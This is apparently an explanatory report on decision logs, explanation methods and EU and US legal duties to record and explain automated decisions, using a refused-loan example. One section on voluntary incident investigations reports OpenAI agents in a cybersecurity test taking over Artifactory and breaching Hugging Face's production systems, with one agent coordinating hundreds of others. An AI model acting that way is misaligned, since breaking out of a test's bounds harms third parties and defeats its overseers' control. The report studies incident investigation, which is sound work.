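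Public investigations are a biased sample. Crashes and security breaches attract far more attention than a refused loan, and logs are especially useful for investigating them because these events unfold over time. A lender may use SHAP to answer a complaint that never becomes public. Engineers at Uber or Tesla may also have used importance scores internally without publishing them. Four cases are too few to estimate how often logs or explanations are used.

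The Apple Card case is a partial answer to the objection, because it concerned credit, where importance scores are most common, and the published evidence still consisted of records, interviews and statistics. But the complaint was about discrimination against a group. An importance score or a counterfactual explanation might have played a larger role in a dispute over why one person was refused credit. The four cases therefore show that major investigations can succeed without these methods, but they don't show that the methods are useless in smaller disputes.

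Investigators used counterfactual reasoning more often than formal counterfactual explanations. They asked whether different brakes, software or safeguards would have prevented the harm. Formal explanations, which search for the smallest change to a model's inputs that would alter its output, would not have answered those questions, because the changes that mattered were to the system around the model or to the way people used it.

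### Limited and voluntary investigations

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), says that investigations of recent AI incidents, including the Hugging Face breach, produced concrete lessons. But it criticises them for being limited and voluntary, and for leaving important questions unanswered.

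The terms of METR's investigation support this criticism. OpenAI set the dates that the investigation covered and could remove any non-public information from the report. It allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while METR's private report had more than 100. Several questions were outside the agreed scope, including how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's own investigation was adequate. OpenAI has since described how similar behaviour increased during training, but METR did not verify that account.

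Limited data could also have led to mistakes. OpenAI originally planned for METR to spend two days on site, with about 285 transcripts that the company had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. METR noted gaps, and OpenAI invited the team back twice and eventually supplied a much larger set. METR learned only on the third visit that "PHASEONE", which it had taken for a stage of a project, was the name of an agent. One agent with that name had coordinated hundreds of others.

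Voluntary access had advantages. METR published its report about six weeks after the attack, whereas the NTSB took 20 months to investigate Tempe. METR praised OpenAI's openness and said the company had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where noted in the report. But METR also acknowledged that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outside investigators had affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. An investigator with a legal right to the evidence would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

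GovAI recommends requiring independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses, and specifying which data developers must preserve. Near misses matter because they can reveal dangerous behaviour early. The takeover of Artifactory, which OpenAI discovered on 5 July, revealed much of the behaviour that led to the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI restarted its tests two days later, and the agents reached Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July. An outside investigation could have prevented the breach only if OpenAI had kept the tests paused during the investigation.

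## What must organisations record and explain by law?

In the European Union, a lender whose software refuses someone a loan already has to explain the decision if that person asks. But the EU's AI Act won't require a log of such decisions until December 2027 at the earliest. The duties to record, explain, investigate and disclose come from several laws, which start at different times and often bind different companies. The table shows the main ones in early December 2026:

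| Duty | Who owes it | Start | Record most likely to meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep logs (EU AI Act) | Provider and deployer | 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring | Decision log |
| Explain a decision based on high-risk AI (EU AI Act) | Deployer | Unclear | Decision log and counterfactual explanation |
| Explain an automated decision (EU data protection law) | Organisation that made the decision | 2018 | Counterfactual explanation, with the inputs from the log |
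| Give reasons for refusing credit (US law) | Lender | 1970s | Importance scores or counterfactual explanation |
| Investigate a serious incident (EU AI Act) | Provider | Unclear | Decision log and a saved copy of the system |
| Disclose evidence in court (EU product liability law) | Mostly manufacturers | Products sold after 9 December 2026 | Decision log |

### Logs under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its most detailed duties for "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists many of the uses that count as high-risk, including recruitment, access to public benefits and assessing people's creditworthiness. A system's provider develops it, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name, while the deployer uses it. A lender that builds its own scoring model is both provider and deployer.

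Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the amended Act, gives the current wording of the three articles on logs:

- Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must help people spot risks and major modifications, and help the provider and deployer monitor the system.
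- Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs under its control for at least six months.
- Article 26(6) requires the same of the deployer.

The Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, what input led to a match, and who verified the result. Mahale points out that the Act sets no such minimum for credit scoring or any other Annex III use. A lender could therefore argue that a log of scores and faults satisfies Article 12, even if it omits the threshold in force on the day of the decision.

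Only a decision log can meet these duties, because importance scores and counterfactual explanations don't record events. But a log that complies with the Act may still contain too little to reconstruct a decision.

Article 18 requires the provider to keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market, which Mahale notes is twenty times the minimum for logs. The documentation describes how the system works in general, so it can show that a lender's model uses the credit bureau's file, but not what the file contained on the morning of 3 March.

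Six months is also short compared with the time people take to complain. If our applicant complained in October about a refusal in March, a lender that kept logs only for the minimum period could have deleted the entry. But the Act requires a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system, which may be longer. Banks and other regulated financial institutions must keep the logs with the records that financial services law requires. Data protection law can also set a different period, since logs often contain personal data.

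### The delay to the logging duties

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Less than a month before then, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment among the postponed uses.

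Older systems may be exempt from the duties for much longer. Under Article 111(2), if a high-risk system was already on the market at the start date, the Act applies to its operators only if its design later changes significantly. According to the explanatory text of the new regulation, a company can also keep selling copies of the same model if the design stays the same. A lender could therefore run an old scoring model well into the 2030s without the Act requiring any logs. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

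CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, have drafted a technical standard, prEN 18229-1, that may eventually specify what a log should contain. According to Mahale, the draft was open for comment until 20 August 2026 and is not public. The European Commission listed no contents when it requested the standard. It asked the two bodies to cover everything in Article 12, which leaves the contents largely open.

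Following a standard is voluntary, but a company that follows one is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. This presumption begins only when the EU cites the standard in its Official Journal, and Mahale found no AI Act standard cited there by September. Companies preparing now must therefore choose their own log fields.

### Cars and military systems

The AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so its logging rules would not apply to a military AI weapon that attacked the wrong target.

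Cars come mainly under vehicle safety law, and only a few articles of the AI Act apply to them. The EU's General Safety Regulation has required event data recorders in all new cars since July 2024. These record measurements such as speed and braking around the time of a collision. This data would help establish how a car moved, but not what its software perceived, which the Tempe investigators also needed to know. The same regulation has separate recorder requirements for automated vehicles.

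### The right to an explanation in Article 86

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer uses a high-risk system's output to make a decision about them. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect on the person, and they must believe it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers every Annex III use except critical infrastructure, such as electricity supply and road traffic.

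The deployer must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in reaching the decision and of the decision's "main elements". Mahale argues that neither requires the deployer to explain how the system produced its output. This is a fair reading of the text, although it would be hard to describe the main elements of our lender's refusal without mentioning what the score was based on.

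A decision log can show the system's role. In the loan example, the log shows that the score decided the case and that no person reviewed it. The two counterfactual explanations would help explain the main elements of the decision, because they show that the refusal depended on the change of address together with at least one missed payment. SHAP scores for the prediction would be a poor substitute, because they rank the change of address last.

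### Whether Article 86 already applies

Mahale argues that Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, because the Act applies from that date unless Article 113 sets another one. The new regulation postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX. If this is right, there is a sixteen-month gap in which people can demand explanations but nobody has to keep the logs behind them.

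Two law firms' summaries support this reading, though neither discusses Article 86 specifically in the relevant passages. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes the delay as limited to Chapter III. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives 2 August as the date when the remaining provisions began to apply, unless the new regulation had postponed them. The reason for the delay also supports this reading, because a lender doesn't need a technical standard to tell someone why it refused a loan.

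But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6, which sets the rules for what counts as high-risk, is in the postponed part of the Act. The heading of Annex III describes its contents as the systems "referred to in Article 6(2)". Article 6(3) also exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, such as those performing a narrow procedural task. Until Article 6 applies, it is unclear who could use that exemption.

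The official guidance doesn't yet settle such questions. Kowalski (2026), a partner at the law firm DAC Beachcroft, noted in August that the Commission's guidance on classifying high-risk systems was still a draft. The Act's deadline for that guidance was 2 February.

A supporter of Mahale's reading could reasonably reply that Article 86 refers to systems "listed in Annex III", and anyone can read the list. Article 111(2) is a more serious difficulty. Under that article, the Act as a whole applies to operators of high-risk systems already on the market before December 2027 only after a significant change in design, and "operators" includes deployers. Every system in use today was on the market before that date, so the article, read literally, exempts its deployer from Article 86 as well as from the logging duties.

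Article 111(2) can be read more narrowly, as a grace period for the technical requirements. The explanatory text is mostly about providers that want to keep selling a system. The literal reading would also leave Article 86 with almost no effect before December 2027, which is odd if lawmakers chose not to postpone it. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, describes the whole legal framework for high-risk systems as postponed, but it is too brief to be strong evidence.

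Most likely, Article 86 is formally in force but few people, if any, can rely on it yet. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the matter. Enforcement may also be uneven. The Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for listed infringements, including deployers' failure to keep logs. Article 86 is not on the list, so penalties for refusing an explanation depend largely on national law.

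### Explanations under data protection law

If software refuses someone a loan, they usually have a more secure right to an explanation under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, than under Article 86 of the AI Act. Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when an organisation makes a significant decision about them solely by automated means. Article 86 applies only where no other EU law provides the same right, so it mostly matters when a person makes the final decision with help from AI.

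The Court of Justice explained what "meaningful information" requires in February 2025, in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused someone a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found them not creditworthy enough. The court held that the person could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough.

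Under the ruling, the Austrian court could accept a counterfactual statement, which tells the person how far different personal data would have led to a different result, as a sufficiently clear explanation. The ruling doesn't require explanations to take this form or hold that such a statement is always enough.

One counterfactual explanation might not be enough for our applicant. "Without the recent change of address, we would have approved your application" is correct, but it leaves out the two missed payments that the lender also relied on. The court expects people to be able to understand which of their data the system used and how, partly so that they can contest the decision. An applicant who has never heard of the bureau's record can't dispute it. A safer explanation would list the three inputs from the log and give both counterfactuals.

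The lowered threshold is a harder case because it is not personal data, so a statement about how different data would have changed the result would not mention it. The applicant could argue that the threshold is part of the procedure the lender applied, but the ruling doesn't decide this.

Importance scores are less suitable because the explanation has to describe the procedure that the organisation actually applied, and LIME's scores only approximate it. A customer can also learn little from a list of SHAP scores such as "30, 30, 15" without the baseline and the threshold.

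The court held that a company can't refuse to give an explanation simply by objecting, as companies often do, that it would reveal trade secrets. The company must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. This would let a company disclose its full set of counterfactual explanations to a judge without publishing its model.

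People applying for consumer credit should also have rights under the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026. When a creditworthiness check involves automated processing, the consumer can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic of the processing, and can ask for a person to review the decision. The uncertainty about Article 86 therefore has limited practical importance for ordinary consumer loans. It matters more in recruitment, where a manager often makes the final choice.

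EU lawmakers may still change these rights. White & Case reported in summer 2026 that the Commission's proposed amendments to the GDPR were under negotiation.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required American lenders to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Regulation B, which implements it, normally gives a lender 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant. The lender must either state its reasons or tell the applicant that they can request them.

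The lender must give specific reasons, and these must be the principal ones. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. According to the official commentary on the regulation, the reasons must be factors the scoring system actually used, and the lender can't leave out a principal reason, though giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

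Importance scores suit this duty better than they suit any of the European duties, because the lender has to rank its reasons. Under the commentary, a lender can do this by comparing the applicant's points for each factor with the average among either applicants who only just passed or all applicants. It can also use another method that gives substantially similar results.

The two methods use different baselines, and in the loan example they can produce different rankings. Suppose that the lender treats the missed payments as one factor worth 60 points:

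| Comparison group | Typical member | Factor that stands out most |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who only just passed | Has a missed payment but has not moved (60 points) | Change of address |
| All applicants | Has no missed payment | Missed payments |

The lender could defend either ranking, although one suggests that it refused the applicant for moving house and the other for a poor payment record. In this case it should give both reasons, since the refusal depended on both. But a lender whose model uses fifty features has to leave most of them out, so its choice of baseline affects which reasons it gives applicants.

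The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, issued two circulars on how these rules apply to complex models. In the first, from May 2022, it says that a lender can't use the excuse that its model is too complicated to explain. It also warns that post-hoc explanations are approximations and that a lender must be able to validate their accuracy. In the second, from September 2023, it says that a lender can't tick the nearest reason on the CFPB's sample form if that reason is inaccurate or too vague.

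One or both circulars may no longer be in effect. The CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so a lender should confirm the status of each circular before relying on it. Withdrawing a circular would remove an official interpretation but leave the main duty in place, because Congress wrote the requirement to give specific reasons into the Act. Regulation B and its commentary add most of the detail.

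Another American law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, would help with the bureau's error. A lender that refuses credit because of a bureau's report must name the bureau and tell the applicant that they can get a free copy of the report and dispute mistakes. The applicant could then discover someone else's missed payment in the file even if the lender's stated reasons were vague.

Regulation B also has a longer retention period than the AI Act. A lender must generally keep a consumer's application, the information it used to evaluate it and any written reasons for 25 months after notifying them of the decision. For a refusal on 3 March 2026, that means until April 2028. The rule effectively requires lenders to keep part of a decision log, though it was not written with model versions or thresholds in mind.

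### Investigating serious incidents

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A provider normally has up to 15 days to report after becoming aware of an incident, but only 10 if someone has died and 2 if critical infrastructure has been disrupted. It can send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

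Under Article 73(6), the provider must then investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. Before telling the authorities, it must not investigate in any way that alters the system and could affect later evaluation of the causes. For example, it could replay the incident on a saved copy, but it would have to tell the authorities before adjusting the live model to remove the fault.

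Article 73 gives evidence only limited protection. It restricts investigations that alter the system, but a routine monthly update is not an investigation. A provider could arguably retrain its model as usual after an incident and lose the old version, unless another rule or an order from the authorities stopped it. The article also does not list the records the provider must have kept before the incident.

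Such an investigation would naturally start with the decision log. Investigators can then check possible causes by running counterfactual tests on a saved copy of the system. Importance scores might help them choose what to test, but the scores alone could not meet the duty.

Mahale reads Article 73(6) as in force since August 2026. That reading is open to the same doubts as with Article 86, because Article 73 also covers only high-risk systems. This limit also excludes many incidents involving agents. For example, the agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a cybersecurity test, which is not one of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III.

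Other parts of the Act may cover such cases. Since August 2025, providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to track and document serious incidents and report them to the European Commission's AI Office. The National Law Review notes that the 2026 amendments did not delay the rules for these models.

The amendments also gave the AI Office a new power over many systems built on the provider's own general-purpose model. The Office can order the provider to explain its system and to keep all the data and documents needed to assess whether it has complied. Such an order could protect agent logs that the provider would otherwise delete after 30 days, but only if the Office issues it before they are deleted.

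### Proving a defect in court

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for damage caused by defective products, whether or not they were careless, and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. It covers products that go on the market after that date, while the 1985 directive continues to govern older ones.

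If a country is late in passing the national legislation a directive requires, its residents may have to wait for the new rules, because people generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. Judges must still interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can.

The directive lets a court order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it holds, once a claimant has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. The court can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand, so a raw log in a company's own format might not be enough.

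The claimant still has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. But the court must presume some of this in certain situations:

| Situation | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer fails to disclose evidence as ordered | The product was defective |
| The product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
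| An obvious malfunction caused the damage in normal use | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| The case is excessively difficult to prove, and the claimant shows that a defect or causal link is likely | A defect, a causal link or both |

The manufacturer can rebut each presumption with evidence. The last one was written for cases such as those involving complex AI systems. According to the directive's explanatory text, a claimant doesn't have to explain how an AI system works to show that proof is excessively difficult.

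The first presumption makes it risky to withhold a log. If a European court ordered a car maker to produce crash data and the company failed to do so, as Tesla did for years in the Benavides case, the court would have to presume that the car was defective unless the company proved otherwise.

This pressure is weaker when the company has lawfully deleted its logs, because the duty covers only evidence "at its disposal". People can usually sue for up to ten years after a product goes on the market, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. A company that kept its logs for only six months would often have nothing left to disclose. But it would also have lost evidence that might have cleared it, which gives careful companies a reason to keep logs for longer.

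The directive also increases the legal risk of missing logging functions. Its explanatory text gives the example of a product that can't record information about its operation as the law requires. This failure can lead a court to presume that the product is defective. The directive could therefore strengthen Article 12 of the AI Act once that article applies.

A decision log is the most valuable of the three records in such a case. Counterfactual tests can support a claim about causation, as when Volvo simulated the Tempe crash with its own emergency braking switched on. A feature importance score would rarely prove a defect or a causal link.

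None of this would help our loan applicant, because the directive covers injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of personal data files, but not purely financial losses. Discrimination alone is not enough for a claim either. The Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI in a wider range of claims, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. An applicant who sues over a refused loan must therefore rely on national rules of evidence and the GDPR.

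### The gap between who must explain and who holds the records

The AI Act requires the deployer to explain a decision, although the provider usually knows far more about how the system works. *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (Jankov and Piernot, 2026) says that the organisation that must explain a decision often doesn't hold the evidence it needs. Companies that connect their software to an AI service often log the inputs and outputs, but not the model version, the prompt, the documents retrieved or the thresholds. The supplier may also update or replace the model, so nobody can later tell which version produced a disputed result.

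The logging duties don't close this gap, because providers and deployers have to keep logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control". If an agent uses one company's model, another's search tool and a third's database, each company may hold part of the record, and Mahale notes that nobody has to hold all of it.

Some other articles of the AI Act should help deployers and providers once they apply:

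- Article 13 requires the provider to give deployers instructions for interpreting the system's output and, where relevant, for collecting and reading its logs.
- Article 25(4) requires the provider to have a written agreement with its own suppliers about the information and technical access it needs. Free and open-source tools are mostly exempt.
- Article 21(2) lets authorities demand the logs that a provider controls.

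All three are in the part of the Act postponed to December 2027 for Annex III systems. None clearly entitles a deployer to the provider's log of a particular decision. A national regulator that can't get information about an underlying general-purpose model can ask the AI Office to obtain it, but a rejected applicant can't make that request.

Data protection law sometimes places the duty to explain on the organisation that holds the evidence. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The agency then has to explain its score, which is sensible because it has the model and can rerun it with different inputs.

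But the agency may not know the lender's threshold. It can tell the applicant that the score would have been 60 instead of 75 without the change of address, but not whether 60 would have met the threshold. The lender knows the threshold but may be unable to recalculate the score. If so, neither company can produce a complete counterfactual explanation alone, even though each may have met its legal duty.

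A lender can deal with most of this in its contract before it buys a scoring service. It can require the supplier to attach a version number to every score, give notice of updates, keep old versions for as long as customers can bring claims, and rerun a past case on request. The lender would still have to log its own thresholds and any human review, because the supplier never sees them.
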